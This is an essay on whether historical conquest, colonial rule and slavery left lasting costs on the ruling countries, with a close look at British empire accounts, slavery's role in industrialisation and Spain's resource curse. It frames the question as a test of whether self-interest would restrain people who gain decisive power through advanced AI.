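# Whether historical conquerors and exploiters paid lasting costs, and what that implies for restraint by those who control powerful AI

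## The question, and what counts as a lasting cost

Domination means ruling or exploiting other people by force and without their consent. Its best-known forms are conquest, colonial rule and slavery. Whether those who dominate others end up worse off for it is an old question in political economy. Adam Smith doubted in the 1770s that colonies were worth keeping, and in 1793 Jeremy Bentham wrote a polemic titled *Emancipate Your Colonies*. The question has lately become relevant to AI. A government, a company or a small group with far more capable AI than anybody else might be able to dominate everybody else. If dominators usually end up worse off, such a group would have a selfish reason to hold back.

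At first sight, history doesn't show whether domination benefits a country in the long run, because there are examples on both sides. According to *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas* (O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, 1998), Europe and its overseas possessions and settlements covered 84 per cent of the world's land surface by 1914. Britain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium have since given up nearly all of what they held, and they are among the richest countries in the world. Other empires fared worse. The victors of the First World War broke up the Habsburg Empire and shared out the provinces and colonies of Germany and Turkey. Spain and Portugal, the first to build empires overseas, were slow to industrialise. Germany, Italy and Japan had lost all their conquests by 1945, without compensation, but are rich today.

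### The argument under test

The argument for restraint has four premises:

1. Domination brings lasting penalties on those who practise it.
2. The people who decide whether to dominate foresee those penalties.
3. They bear enough of the penalties themselves to care.
4. The same would hold for people who control powerful AI.

If all four are true, self-interest counsels restraint.

Most of the popular interest is in premise 1. A current version comes from Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who wrote *Goliath's Curse* (2025), a history of societal collapse. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026) reports a talk to first-year students in which Kemp described large coercive societies ("Goliaths") where wealth becomes political power, the powerful extract more and more from everyone else, and the weakened society eventually collapses. Kemp also applied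 the lesson to AI, but to argue for democratic control of the technology, not to predict that its owners will suffer.

The argument could fail even if premise 1 is true. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura conclude that statesmen, generals and investors repeatedly underestimated the expense and risk of empire over five centuries. A cost that nobody expects cannot restrain anybody, so this finding supports premise 1 but weakens premise 2. The two historians partly infer it from how long European governments kept up colonial rule, reasoning that those governments must have believed it would be profitable. Alternatively, the people making the decisions may have known the cost well enough while others paid it, in which case premise 3 would fail. The same paper offers some support for this explanation, since the taxes that funded empire did not fall especially on the people who made the most money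 from it.

The four premises matter only for whether self-interest will help restrain those who could dominate others. Domination is wrong or not regardless of them, because a conqueror who never suffers for a conquest has still carried it out, and the victims are no better off.

Premise 4 is about people. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the people most likely to seize power with advanced AI are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a company might do it with a lead of only a few months, because a short lead in time becomes a very large lead in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling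 the future at about 23 per cent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The chance is lower for routes with only a company leader, at about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These figures are one writer's gut estimates combined with a simple model, and they have wide ranges.

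AI systems that take power for themselves are a separate danger. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about extreme power concentration, reports that some people object to this separation because most takeovers would involve both human and AI power-seeking, and the distinction would look blurry at the time. That may well be true, but prison or the loss of a family fortune works as a penalty because people fear it, and it is not clear what would work the same way on an AI.

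### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a cost afterward. Acker, in *Deterrence*, suggests that the threat of a penalty helps explain why most motorists pay at parking meters. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. In an example from Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, an anti-theft device and an empty back seat in a parked car make a thief more likely to try an easier target. Swan also lists cameras, which seem to work at least partly by punishment, since they don't physically prevent a break-in. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* points out that the two kinds also overlap in war. A defender who fights back hard makes conquest less likely to succeed and increases the attacker's losses.

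The argument from history is that a conquest would succeed but the conqueror would come to regret it, because of punishment or something that works like it. If a flood of colonial silver ruins a conqueror's own industries, no one has threatened or punished the conqueror, but the prospect of that ruin might restrain a far-sighted ruler as well as a threat would.

Punishment deters only if the would-be aggressor believes it will follow the deed, when those who threatened it may have lost the means or the will to impose it. Denial avoids this weakness, because a country with good enough defences does not need its neighbours to worry about the long run. So if the historical penalties turn out to be weak, that would count against the four premises but would not be evidence for or against denial.

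### Who pays, and when

A lasting cost is a loss, compared with what would otherwise have happened, that the dominator or the dominator's heirs still bear a generation or more later. Britain's national debt shows how this can happen. Interest and other charges on it took 56 per cent of tax revenue in the 1820s, and O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura treat the debt as a reminder of how much Britain had spent to acquire, extend and keep its empire. Some of those taxpayers were children, or not yet born, when ministers chose to go to war.

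It would be loose to say that "Britain" paid. There are at least five candidates, and they can fare very differently.

- **The state** can lose territory, power or its existence, as Austria-Hungary did in 1918.
- **Taxpayers** in the metropole (the country that rules an empire, as distinct from its colonies) pay for the armies and the administration. In 1936 Grover Clark worked out what France had spent on its colonies between 1894 and 1934, counting civil expenditure and a share of the armed forces in proportion to colonial trade. The total came to 21 per cent of the gross value of that trade. Since profit is only a part of the value of trade, this is a heavy charge.
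- **Elites**, meaning the investors, planters and merchants who profit most, can lose their property. When colonies became independent, new governments took over many European assets, and the former rulers usually failed to obtain compensation.
- **Rulers** can lose office, liberty or life.
- **Descendants** of any of these can inherit a debt or fail to inherit a fortune, and they had no say in the matter.

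Premise 3 depends on the decision-maker's share, the fraction of a penalty that falls on the people who chose the act rather than on others in their country. This share can be close to zero even when the penalty is enormous. A king who conquers a province and dies in bed thirty years before it revolts bears none of the penalty. The prospect of a revolt could restrain him only to the extent that he foresaw it and cared about his heirs or his country. A coup, by contrast, can remove a ruler and leave the taxpayers no worse off than before.

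When a cost falls matters as much as who bears it. *Attempting* domination takes money and lives whether or not the attempt succeeds. Governments quickly forgot these costs after a success. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura note that wars of conquest appear in the national accounts as one-off outlays, then usually drop out of sight unless the state had borrowed to pay for them. *Maintaining* domination requires garrisons, officials and inducements to local collaborators every year, and for the European empires this expense rose dramatically during and after the First World War. Both are costs of getting or keeping something. A *penalty after success* falls on the dominator for having dominated, and giving up the territory does not necessarily end it. Examples include reparations, a prosecution and a neighbour's revenge.

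Some cases are hard to classify. After 1945 France, the Netherlands and Portugal fought long wars against independence movements in Algeria, Indonesia, Angola and elsewhere, and O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura expect the final accounts to show "all costs and no benefits". Much of the expense is better counted as a cost of maintaining an empire than as a penalty for having had one, because the three governments could have left sooner. Britain's withdrawal cost less for the size of its empire.

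The costs of an attempt, an occupation and a later reckoning can also change independently. Forethought observes that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Loyal AI systems could take over that work, which would reduce the cost of maintaining control whatever happened to the other costs.

### Compared with what?

Britain and France appear on the list of rich former empires partly because they still exist. Fazal reports in *State Death* that half of the countries on an 1816 map of the world no longer do. A conqueror whose state has disappeared is missing from a table of today's national incomes, even though a state can hardly suffer a heavier penalty. Looking only at survivors therefore makes domination seem safer than it was. It is hard to say how much safer, because many of the vanished states were victims of conquest rather than conquerors, so the figure of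 half does not measure how often empires disappeared. Fazal also finds that states have rarely disappeared since 1945, which makes the nineteenth-century record a poor guide to the present risk.

Lists of dead states are also selective. Lemke's recent book on the subject, as Gleditsch describes it, covers more cases than earlier research, including contenders that held territory without outside recognition, as Somaliland does. This selectivity matters when estimating the cost of attempting conquest. A warlord who set out to build an empire and lost in the second year left no empire to study, so a sample of empires will contain too few failures.

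Writers on collapse run the opposite risk, of starting with societies that fell. Even if every one of Kemp's Goliaths had entrenched inequality before it fell, judging how dangerous the inequality was would also require knowing how many equally unequal societies did not fall, and how long they lasted. Kemp's other claim, that more equal societies are more likely to survive crises, carries more weight because it compares more and less equal societies. But it is about inequality, and a society can be unequal at home without ruling anyone abroad.

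To know what conquest did to an empire, we need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the conquest. Even a complete list of past and present empires would not provide one. Britain had productive farms, cheap energy and a skilled workforce as well as colonies, so its income today doesn't show whether the colonies made it richer or poorer than it would otherwise have been. Spain had an empire and grew slowly, but that alone doesn't show whether the empire slowed its growth. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think that losing most of its American colonies by 1825 may even have helped the Spanish economy in the long run.

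In one of the better-known counterfactuals for Britain, the economic historian Michael Edelstein supposed that Britain had lost political control of its empire, and that the territories then put higher tariffs on British goods and developed more slowly. The resulting fall in British exports to them would have cut national income by between 1.6 and 4.3 per cent in 1870, and by between 4.9 and 6.5 per cent in 1913. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura explain that these are upper limits, because the calculation assumes that the workers and capital that made goods for the colonies would have stood idle, when many would have made other goods for other buyers. Spanish exporters, for example, recovered quickly after Spain lost the protected markets of Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898. With adjustments of that kind, the two historians think the net gain to Britain from trade with its empire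 may have been as low as 2 per cent of national product.

The result depends a good deal on assumptions about tariffs and idle workers, and even more on the question asked. Edelstein asked what Britain would have lost, in the short run, by giving up an empire it already had. By 1870 some of the conquests were over a century old, and the money and lives they took were gone whatever Britain did next. What Britain would have been like if it had never conquered anything is a much larger question, and O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura consider the gains from trade and empire impossible to quantify for the centuries before 1815.

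## Whether empire and slavery made the ruling countries richer

Historians have the best figures for the years from 1846 to 1914, when Britain had moved to free trade and world commerce was fairly open. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura conclude that the European economies gained little from their empires in those years. They think the empires had at best become "economically irrelevant" to Europe's long-run development. Newer work on colonial tribute and slavery suggests larger gains, but mostly from an earlier period.

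The financial effects of empire on the ruling country came from trade, returns on investment, emigration and tribute, as well as defence and administration, which were plainly costs. Most of the argument is about how large the other items were and who in the ruling country received the money.

### Trade, investment and emigration

Ruling a trading partner makes a country richer only if the trade is larger, or on better terms, than it would have been anyway. In the late nineteenth century the difference was probably small. Every European country with usable statistics, even Britain, traded more with the rest of the world than with its own empire, although in Britain's case the gap was closing. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura found it difficult to name a colonial import that Europeans could not have bought elsewhere at about the same price, and some European consumers would have paid less.

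Exports are a more plausible source of gain, because an independent colony might have taxed goods from its former ruler. Edelstein's upper limits for Britain's gain, which reached 6.5 per cent of national income in 1913, assumed that the territories would have fared fairly badly without British rule. Many Victorians expected worse, with India falling into anarchy. Radicals of the time thought that a gradual withdrawal would leave trade about where it was, in which case political control was worth almost nothing to British exporters. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think the radicals were probably right.

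If Britain gained little, the other ruling countries gained even less. Italy, Germany and Belgium took colonies late and got poor territories with few people. Some industries and towns did well, such as the cotton mills of Catalonia, Portuguese shipping and Dutch shipbuilding, but they were too small a part of their national economies to change the overall result.

Defenders of empire argue that free trade depended on British power, which depended on the empire. If so, Edelstein's calculation misses the main benefit, which would be the whole open trading system and not only its colonial part. Trade statistics can't settle this, because nobody knows what trading system would have existed without the British Empire. But even if the defenders are right, the benefit went to every trading country, including Denmark and Sweden, which had sold colonies to larger powers. Europe would then have gained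 from some country having an empire, which gives any one country less reason to want its own.

Returns on colonial investment were also unimpressive. The surviving business records are sparse, but they don't support Lenin's claim that European capitalists needed colonies because profits at home were falling. In the early twentieth century, British, French and Dutch investors showed no marked preference for their own empires over foreign countries, and the typical return in the colonies was ordinary, although a few risky ventures made a great deal of money. The largest study of the British case, Davis and Huttenback's *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1987), covers 1860 to 1912. According to Rasor's summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, it found that investment at home was as profitable as investment abroad.

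Investing abroad may even have slowed growth at home. The English writer J. A. Hobson argued in 1902 that a nation would do better to invest its savings at home, or in independent countries, than in its colonies. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura lean towards this view for Britain and France, because money spent acquiring, developing and defending colonies was not available to modernise domestic industry. How much this slowed growth is unclear, because it depends on whether domestic industry was short of capital. If home and foreign returns were about equal, domestic industry may not have been short of capital.

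Of the possible benefits of empire, emigration is the easiest to assess, because Europeans evidently did not need to rule a country to move there. The British Empire did give unemployed workers somewhere to go, and it gave ambitious Scots and Irish a way to rise. But the British, Dutch, French and Italian figures do not show that emigrants especially favoured the colonies. Large-scale Spanish migration to Cuba began only after Cuba became independent. Migrants also seem to have sent more money home from the United States and the South American republics than from the colonies.

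### Tribute and Europe's foreign wealth

Tribute is money or goods that a ruler takes without giving anything in return. According to Mukherjee's *How Colonial India Made Modern Britain*, the idea that tribute made Britain rich goes back to Karl Marx and the early Indian nationalists, who called the transfer from India a "drain". The most ambitious recent attempt to measure such transfers is Nievas and Piketty's *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations* (2025), which assembles yearly accounts of trade, foreign income and transfers from 1800 for 57 territories that together cover the whole world.

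Researchers have found that Europeans owned a growing share of the rest of the world until 1914. By then, Europe's net foreign wealth (what Europeans owned abroad minus what foreigners owned in Europe) had reached about 70 per cent of its GDP. The figure was about 180 per cent for Britain and about 140 per cent for France. These assets largely vanished in the decades after 1914.

What is odd about this wealth is how Europe came by it. A country normally builds up foreign assets by selling more abroad than it buys, as Japan and China have done since the 1970s. Europe bought more than it sold in nearly every year from 1800 to 1914. Nievas and Piketty break down the British case by adding up all the surpluses and deficits of the period and dividing by GDP in 1914:

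| Source of Britain's foreign wealth, 1800–1914 | Total, as % of 1914 GDP |
| --- | --- |
| Trade in manufactured goods | +385 |
| Trade in food and raw materials | −653 |
| Services, such as shipping and insurance | +118 |
| Interest, dividends and profits from abroad | +299 |
| Colonial transfers | +42 |

Colonial transfers are the smallest item in the table, but Nievas and Piketty think they were crucial because they came early. Between 1800 and 1840, transfers brought Britain the equivalent of 58 per cent of its 1840 GDP, slightly more than the 52 per cent from foreign investments. Most of this was a regular flow. Britain took tax revenue from India, as the Netherlands did from Indonesia, and British officials and merchants sent home part of what they earned there. Other transfers were lump sums, including the debt that France imposed on Haiti in 1825 and the payment that Britain extracted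 from China after the opium war of 1839 to 1842.

A small yearly flow can become a large stock if its owners reinvest it. Suppose that a country receives tribute worth 0.5 per cent of its GDP every year and puts all of it into foreign assets that earn 4 per cent, while its GDP grows at 2 per cent. Each year the assets grow by a factor of 1.04 and GDP by a factor of 1.02, so the ratio of assets to GDP rises by a factor of 1.04/1.02, or about 1.0196, before the new tribute arrives. After *n* years the assets, as a percentage of GDP, are

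0.5 × (1.0196ⁿ − 1) / 0.0196.

After 50 years this comes to about 42 per cent of GDP, and after 100 years to about 152 per cent. If the country had left the money idle, the total after 50 years would have been 16 per cent. The rates are close to the historical ones. Nievas and Piketty put the return on foreign assets in this period at 3 to 4 per cent and the growth of world GDP at 1 to 2 per cent, both before adjusting for inflation.

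The same arithmetic helps explain how a large stock of assets can bring only a small benefit. Assets worth 42 per cent of GDP that earn 4 per cent yield about 1.7 per cent of GDP a year. That is near the 2 per cent that O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura suggest as a low estimate of Britain's gain from trade with its empire, although the two figures measure different things. In the example, the country also reinvests all the tribute for the first 50 years, so nobody there would have spent any of it during that time.

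Nievas and Piketty also model what would have happened without any of the transfers between 1800 and 1914, with trade unchanged and Europe borrowing to cover the difference. In this scenario, Europe is a large net debtor by 1914, mostly to South and South-East Asia, and India and Indonesia own large parts of Britain and the Netherlands. The effect is so large because returns compound. At the rates in the example above, assets worth 58 per cent of British GDP in 1840 would be worth about 240 per cent by 1914, more than all the foreign wealth Britain actually had.

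This simulation is weak evidence of how much Europe gained, because its result depends heavily on compound interest and on the assumption that Europeans would have gone on importing the same amount of sugar, cotton and tea for over a century while their debt grew. More likely they would have bought less, or exported more, long before 1914. The paper calls the exercise "somewhat artificial" and describes all its simulations as illustrative.

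A further simulation raises the price of food and raw materials by 20 per cent throughout the period. With this change alone, Europe's net foreign debt in 1914 comes to about 160 per cent of its GDP. The 20 per cent figure has some basis, because the extra cost to importers is smaller than the wages owners withheld from forced labourers producing for export. But it is hard to say who would have paid the higher price, or how sellers could have obtained it.

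Işıkara and Mokre (2025) make this point from the left in *Coopt, Empty, Eviscerate*. They admire the data but object that Nievas and Piketty have no theory of how prices form or why some countries have more bargaining power than others. In their Marxist account, unequal exchange is a normal result of competition between economies with different wages and different amounts of capital, so removing a few "distortions" would not end it. Their objection does not depend on the Marxist theory. Without an account of how prices form, a simulation can show how much a 20 per cent price increase would have mattered, but not whether ending colonial rule would have caused it.

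Other critics deny that most of the money was tribute. History Reclaimed, a group of historians who dispute hostile accounts of the British Empire, published a review arguing that nearly all of India's nineteenth-century payments bought something, such as loans raised in London at lower rates than were available in India. The review concedes that the "home charges", which the Indian government paid in Britain out of its budget, are debatable, but says they rarely exceeded 1 per cent of India's national income.

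As the example shows, one per cent a year is not negligible. That the money paid for British officials and soldiers is a weak defence, since Indian taxpayers had no say in whether to hire them. But the critics have a point about how much Britain gained, because an official paid from Indian taxes could have earned something at home. Britain gained only the difference between the two salaries, so counting the whole transfer overstates the gain, much as Edelstein's figures overstate the gain from exports.

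Foreign wealth is also a poor measure of what an empire was worth. Germany held foreign wealth worth about 70 per cent of its GDP in 1914, although its colonies were few and poor. European investors also held large assets in places their countries did not rule, in North America, Latin America and the poorer parts of Europe. Much of this wealth was therefore ordinary savings invested abroad, some of which would otherwise have earned a return at home.

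The two pairs of authors disagree less than it first appears, because O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura begin their accounts in 1846, after the decades when, according to Nievas and Piketty, transfers had most of their effect. Britain may well have gained a good deal from tribute before 1840 and still have been able to give up its colonies with little loss by 1900.

### Slavery and British industry

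The evidence on the earlier period has improved most for slavery. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from the "triangular trade" had financed Britain's Industrial Revolution. Ships carried British goods to Africa, enslaved people to the Americas, and sugar, tobacco and cotton back to Britain. Sceptics replied that these profits were too small. By the usual estimates, the slave trade itself earned profits of only about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Barbara Solow, an economic historian, pointed out that owning plantations was far more lucrative than shipping enslaved people to them. She put the profits from slaveholding at about 5 per cent of GDP, equivalent to roughly 80 per cent of domestic investment. Others doubted that the planters made any money.

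National totals could not resolve this, because too many other things were changing in Britain at the same time. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) instead compared places within England and Wales. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, it compensated the slaveholders, who had to register how many people they held. The records cover about 25,000 recipients and 425,000 enslaved people. The researchers used the recipients' addresses to work out how much slave wealth each of 849 small areas had, and found that areas with more slave wealth had more cotton mills and factory workers.

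That correlation alone proves little, since a place that was already prosperous would have had more money to put into plantations. Testing whether slavery itself made places richer required something that gave some places more slave wealth than others but was unrelated to their economic prospects. The paper used the wind for this.

Bad winds slowed slave ships crossing the Atlantic. On longer voyages, drinking water ran out, disease spread, and more of the captives died. Ten extra days at sea raised the death rate by about 2.3 percentage points, or eight more deaths on a ship carrying 350 people. These deaths lost the traders money, and those with heavy losses were more likely to give up. After five voyages, over a third of the owners whose ships had below-average mortality stayed in the business, compared with less than a fifth of those whose ships had above-average mortality. Traders who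 stayed often went on to buy plantations.

Heblich and colleagues then used family trees to find where the traders' parents, grandparents and great-grandparents had lived, because traders drew relatives and friends back home into the business. This let them compare places by how lucky their slave-trading families had been with the weather. Places with luckier families had more slave wealth in 1833 and were more industrial. Doubling the number of enslaved people held by an area's residents raised its property values by about 17 per cent and the share of its workers in manufacturing by about 17 percentage points.

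Several checks make this persuasive. The lucky and unlucky places had similar property values in 1086 and 1334, long before Britain entered the slave trade. Leaving out everything within 30 kilometres of London, Bristol and Liverpool hardly changes the results. In places that had slave-trading ancestors but no slaveholders by 1833, the authors find little sign of extra industry, which suggests that the money mattered, rather than a taste for risk that ran in the families. The main oddity is that the effects are several times larger than the simple correlation suggests. The authors think the weather mattered most in small places that were short of capital. If so, another pound of slave wealth would have done less for a city like London.

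None of this gives a figure for Britain as a whole. Factories that opened in Lancashire because of slave wealth might otherwise have opened in Kent, in which case slavery would have moved British industry around without adding to it. To estimate the national effect, Heblich and colleagues built a model in which investors can put their savings into local manufacturing or slave plantations. Access to plantations raises the return on saving, so investors save more and end up with more capital both at home and abroad. They then used the model to compare Britain in 1833 with a Britain without the plantations.

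In the model, slavery raised national income by about 3.5 per cent. Income per head was growing at only about 0.3 per cent a year at the time, so the gain equalled around a decade of growth. In the places most heavily involved in slavery, total income was over 40 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. In the least involved places, it was 1.6 per cent lower, because workers and industry had moved away.

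The national figure is less secure than the local evidence because it depends on how one converts compensation into income. The authors assume that compensation covered 40 per cent of the market value of the enslaved people, that a plantation was worth three times the people on it, and that plantations returned 10 per cent a year. Each pound of compensation therefore stands for £7.50 of plantation property and 75 pence of yearly income. With a return of 5 per cent, the income would be half as large. When the authors varied the model's other settings, the gain in national income ranged from about 1 to 4 per cent. The model also has no government, so the gain does not account for the navy that protected the sugar islands or the wars that Britain fought over them.

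A gain of a few per cent supports neither the view that slavery caused the Industrial Revolution nor the view that it hardly mattered. Heblich and colleagues reject both views. The historians David Eltis and Stanley Engerman also deny that slavery was the cause, and the new estimate doesn't contradict them. The argument has since become political in Britain. In *Imperial Mismeasurement*, Lester (2024) attacks a short book in which Kristian Niemietz of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argues that slavery and colonialism made little difference. "Little" may be a fair word for a gain of 3.5 per cent across Britain as a whole, but the effect was much larger in the places where the slaveholders lived.

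The British result does not carry over to every slave society. Britain's plantations were overseas, so British workers did not have to compete with enslaved labour and British institutions did not have to enforce slavery at home, as workers and institutions in the American South did. The economic historian Gavin Wright has argued that slave wealth helped build the South's banks and railways but held back labour-saving technology on its farms. Hoyt Bleakley and Paul Rhode found that land was worth less on the slave side of the border between free and slave states. Both suggest that exploiting people abroad did less harm to the exploiting society than exploiting them at home.

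Empire and slavery may also have brought gains that no set of accounts would capture. In *The Rise of Europe* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued that Atlantic trade, including the slave trade, enriched merchants in north-western Europe, who used their new power to limit the monarchy and secure property rights. They argued that these better institutions then produced growth far beyond the profits of the trade itself, but only where the monarchy was already fairly weak, as in England and the Netherlands, and not in Spain or Portugal. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura give a similar account of Britain, where successful overseas merchants became bankers and members of Parliament and lobbied for laws that suited commerce. It is hard to separate the effects of domination from those of trade, because merchants who had grown rich by trading with independent countries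 might have demanded the same laws.

The same difficulty affects the whole period before 1815. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, despite their doubts about the later empires, think that without four centuries of expansion every European economy would have been poorer and more agricultural in 1815. Some of the benefits came from maize and potatoes, which fed a growing population and would have grown just as well if Europeans had bought the first seeds. But sugar planters could not have taken as much from free workers as they took from enslaved people. On Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, plantation owners took as much as 70 per cent of the island's output in the decades before the revolution there, according to estimates that Nievas and Piketty cite.

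### Who paid and who collected

The costs of empire fell mainly on taxpayers. After 1873 the taxes that Britain, France, Portugal and the Netherlands raised for their empires grew fast enough to worry their governments. India and Indonesia may have paid for much of their own defence, but almost no other colony did. Italy's and Portugal's colonies did not even raise enough to cover their own civil administration.

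Nobody knows exactly how much of the defence budget to charge to the empire. A warship at Gibraltar protected Britain, its trade with Italy and its route to India. Grover Clark's high figure for France rests on one way of dividing up military spending, and other methods give lower figures. Elise Huillery, in *The Black Man's Burden* (2014), found that French West Africa took only 0.29 per cent of French public spending, and that local taxpayers carried a heavy burden because the salaries of French officials absorbed so much of the colony's budget. Denis Cogneau's *Un empire bon marché* (2023; roughly, "an empire on the cheap") makes a similar case for the French empire more widely. These results can be compatible with Clark's, because a cost can be minor for a large country and still exceed what the country gets in return. Huillery studied one group of colonies and compared the cost with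 the whole French budget, whereas Clark compared it with colonial trade, which was small.

O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura also describe the empires before 1914 as cheap. Yearly spending on them was a fairly small part of national product, and giving them up would have cut taxes somewhat but perhaps not sharply. This counts against any claim that empire was ruining the ruling countries. But they raise the possibility of a much larger indirect loss. They suggest that Britain was so occupied with its overseas possessions for decades that it failed to build the alliances and the army that might have deterred Germany in 1914. If so, some of the losses of the First World War should be counted against empire. This depends on whether a better-prepared Britain would have prevented the war, which financial records can't show.

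Davis and Huttenback put the most weight on who paid for the empire and who gained from it. In Rasor's summary, they found that the burden of defence fell on Britain rather than its empire, and that the gains went to the landed and financial elites of south-east England. Avner Offer, an economic historian, has disputed how heavy the burden was. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura cite him for the reply that the colonies and dominions offset some of it between 1914 and 1918 by sending men and supplies to help defend Britain and France. This help was invaluable to the governments that received it, but O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura doubt that it made up for decades of higher taxes. The benefit also went to the country as a whole in 1914, and many of the people who had paid the taxes in the 1870s had died by then.

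Taxpayers and investors overlapped, since a rich man with colonial shares also paid tax. Workers may have gained too. In the model of slavery by Heblich and colleagues, capital owners' income rises by 11 per cent, landowners lose slightly, and workers are about 3 per cent better off because wages rise in the industrial towns. But a shipowner or plantation investor kept nearly all the profit from a protected colony and paid only a small part of the cost of protecting it.

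An empire could be worth having for the merchants and investors who profited most from it, even if it made their country poorer. Historians disagree about how much the ruling countries gained and, for the later nineteenth century, about whether they gained at all. If O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura are right, Britain after 1846 spent money on an empire it didn't need, and most of the taxpayers who funded it had no colonial profits to offset their taxes. If Nievas and Piketty are right, the empire made the country as a whole richer, at least until 1914. In either case, the merchants and investors who profited most, some of whom sat in Parliament, had little financial reason to want the empire to end.

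## How American silver and gold harmed Spain and Portugal

Spain is the best evidence that conquest can impoverish the conqueror. Around 1500 it was one of Europe's leading powers. During the sixteenth century, American silver and gold worth about 9,150 tons of silver reached Europe, mostly through Seville. That was nearly six times Europe's stock in 1492. Yet by the eighteenth century Spain was one of the poorest countries in Western Europe. Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos argue in *American treasure and the decline of Spain* (2022) that the treasure caused this decline.

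Their explanation is a resource curse, the harm a windfall from natural resources can do to a country's other industries and its government. The idea is old, and Spanish writers were already trying to diagnose the country's decline around 1600. The estimate of how much poorer Spain became is new.

### How the treasure did its damage

Economists call the harm to industry Dutch disease, after the Netherlands, where natural gas exports hurt manufacturers in the twentieth century. When Spaniards with American silver wanted more cloth, wine and grain, foreign producers could meet the demand at roughly the usual price. But houses, fresh meat and servants' work had to come from Spain itself, so extra spending on these pushed up their prices, and wages rose too.

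A Spanish clothmaker then had to pay higher wages but could not charge more for the cloth, because customers could buy from Florence or London instead. Profits in clothmaking fell, and workers and capital moved into trades that faced no foreign competition. Spain bought its cloth abroad and paid in silver. In 1675 the writer Alfonso Núñez de Castro still boasted that "all nations train journeymen for Madrid".

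In the simplest version of the theory, industry recovers when the windfall ends. Portugal's own gold rush began in Brazil in the 1690s, and its industry did not recover afterward. In *The Cross of Gold*, Kedrosky and Palma (2025) suggest this was because the country had lost manufacturing experience. Manufacturers find better methods by manufacturing, and a town full of weavers attracts dyers, merchants and apprentices. A country that imports its cloth for several generations misses those improvements and can't easily catch up later.

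The crown's share of the treasure, about a fifth in Spain, harmed government by reducing the king's need to bargain with parliament for taxes. Spain's parliaments stopped meeting around the middle of the seventeenth century, except for ceremonies. The crown spent heavily on wars in Italy and the Netherlands and went bankrupt several times.

Charotti and colleagues doubt Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's claim that Spain's monarchy was already too strong before the treasure arrived. They argue that parliaments in Spain and Portugal met as often as England's until the seventeenth century, and that the English crown had to pay more to borrow.

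The trade records fit the resource curse, but they also fit other explanations. Around 1570, 66 ships a year carried 17,000 sacks of wool out of the port of Santander. By 1622, this had fallen to 11 ships and 605 sacks. Spain was at war for much of this time in Flanders, a major market for Castilian wool, so some of the trade would probably have disappeared even if prices had been stable. Price records point more specifically to the resource curse. The economic historian Mauricio Drelichman found that goods that could not be shipped became much more expensive relative to goods that could, and stayed so for about three decades.

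### Estimating Spain's loss

Charotti and colleagues estimated the loss with synthetic control, a method that compares a country with a weighted average of similar countries. They chose weights that made the average track Spain as closely as possible between 1400 and 1500, before the treasure arrived, and then followed both until 1750. If the match before 1500 was good and nothing else affected Spain alone, the gap that opened afterwards is the effect of the treasure.

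For GDP per head, the artificial Spain is a weighted average of England (73 per cent), Sweden (12 per cent), northern and central Italy (9 per cent) and France (6 per cent). The real Spain was close to 40 per cent richer than this average by 1600 but about 40 per cent poorer by 1750. On average, it was about 12 per cent richer between 1550 and 1600 and about 17 per cent poorer between 1650 and 1750. Over the full 250 years, Spanish income was about 8 per cent lower than it would have been without American silver and gold.

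The authors tried starting dates as early as 1440 and as late as 1530, left out each comparison country in turn, and added Portugal for the years up to 1580. The boom appeared every time, and so did the later fall wherever the data ran late enough to show it. Leaving out a country made the estimates for the last hundred years more erratic. The result for total GDP, unlike the one for GDP per head, did not hold without England.

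England matters a great deal for GDP per head as well. According to figures that Kedrosky and Palma compile, GDP per head between 1500 and 1750 rose by 63 per cent in England and 4 per cent in France, stayed level in Italy and fell by 11 per cent in Sweden. Applying the weights gives the growth of the artificial Spain:

0.73 × 63 + 0.06 × 4 + 0.09 × 0 − 0.12 × 11 ≈ 45 per cent.

All of this growth comes from England. Much of what Spain "lost" by 1750 was therefore the chance to grow as fast as England, which was exceptional. Charotti and colleagues think Spain might have grown that fast without the treasure. That is possible, but France and Italy did not, even though neither was the first to receive American silver.

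The figures are also uncertain, since nobody was measuring GDP in 1600. Historians calculate it for England and Sweden by adding up estimates of what farms, workshops and services produced, and for Spain, France and Italy by working backwards from wages and rents. The two methods tend to give similar results, but it is still awkward to measure Spain one way and most of its comparison group another.

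A newer series for Spain raises a further doubt. Charotti and colleagues describe Spain as one of the world's richest countries around 1500, but the newer series puts it at about 700 dollars a head in 1500 (in 1990 prices), below the six other countries with a figure for that year. By 1750 it had risen to about 810 dollars. Single years are unreliable, though, and the same series gives over 1,000 dollars for 1550. Charotti and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they repeated their analysis with the newer series, but they consider that series less comparable with the other countries' figures.

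Costa, Palma and Reis (2013) preferred real wages to GDP in *The Great Escape?*, a study of Portugal's empire, partly because estimating early GDP requires more assumptions and leaves more to the researcher's discretion. Real wages fell by around half between 1500 and 1800 in Spain and Portugal, but also in Italy, Austria, Germany and France. The decline of Spain and Portugal therefore looks less unusual, and treasure seems less necessary to explain it.

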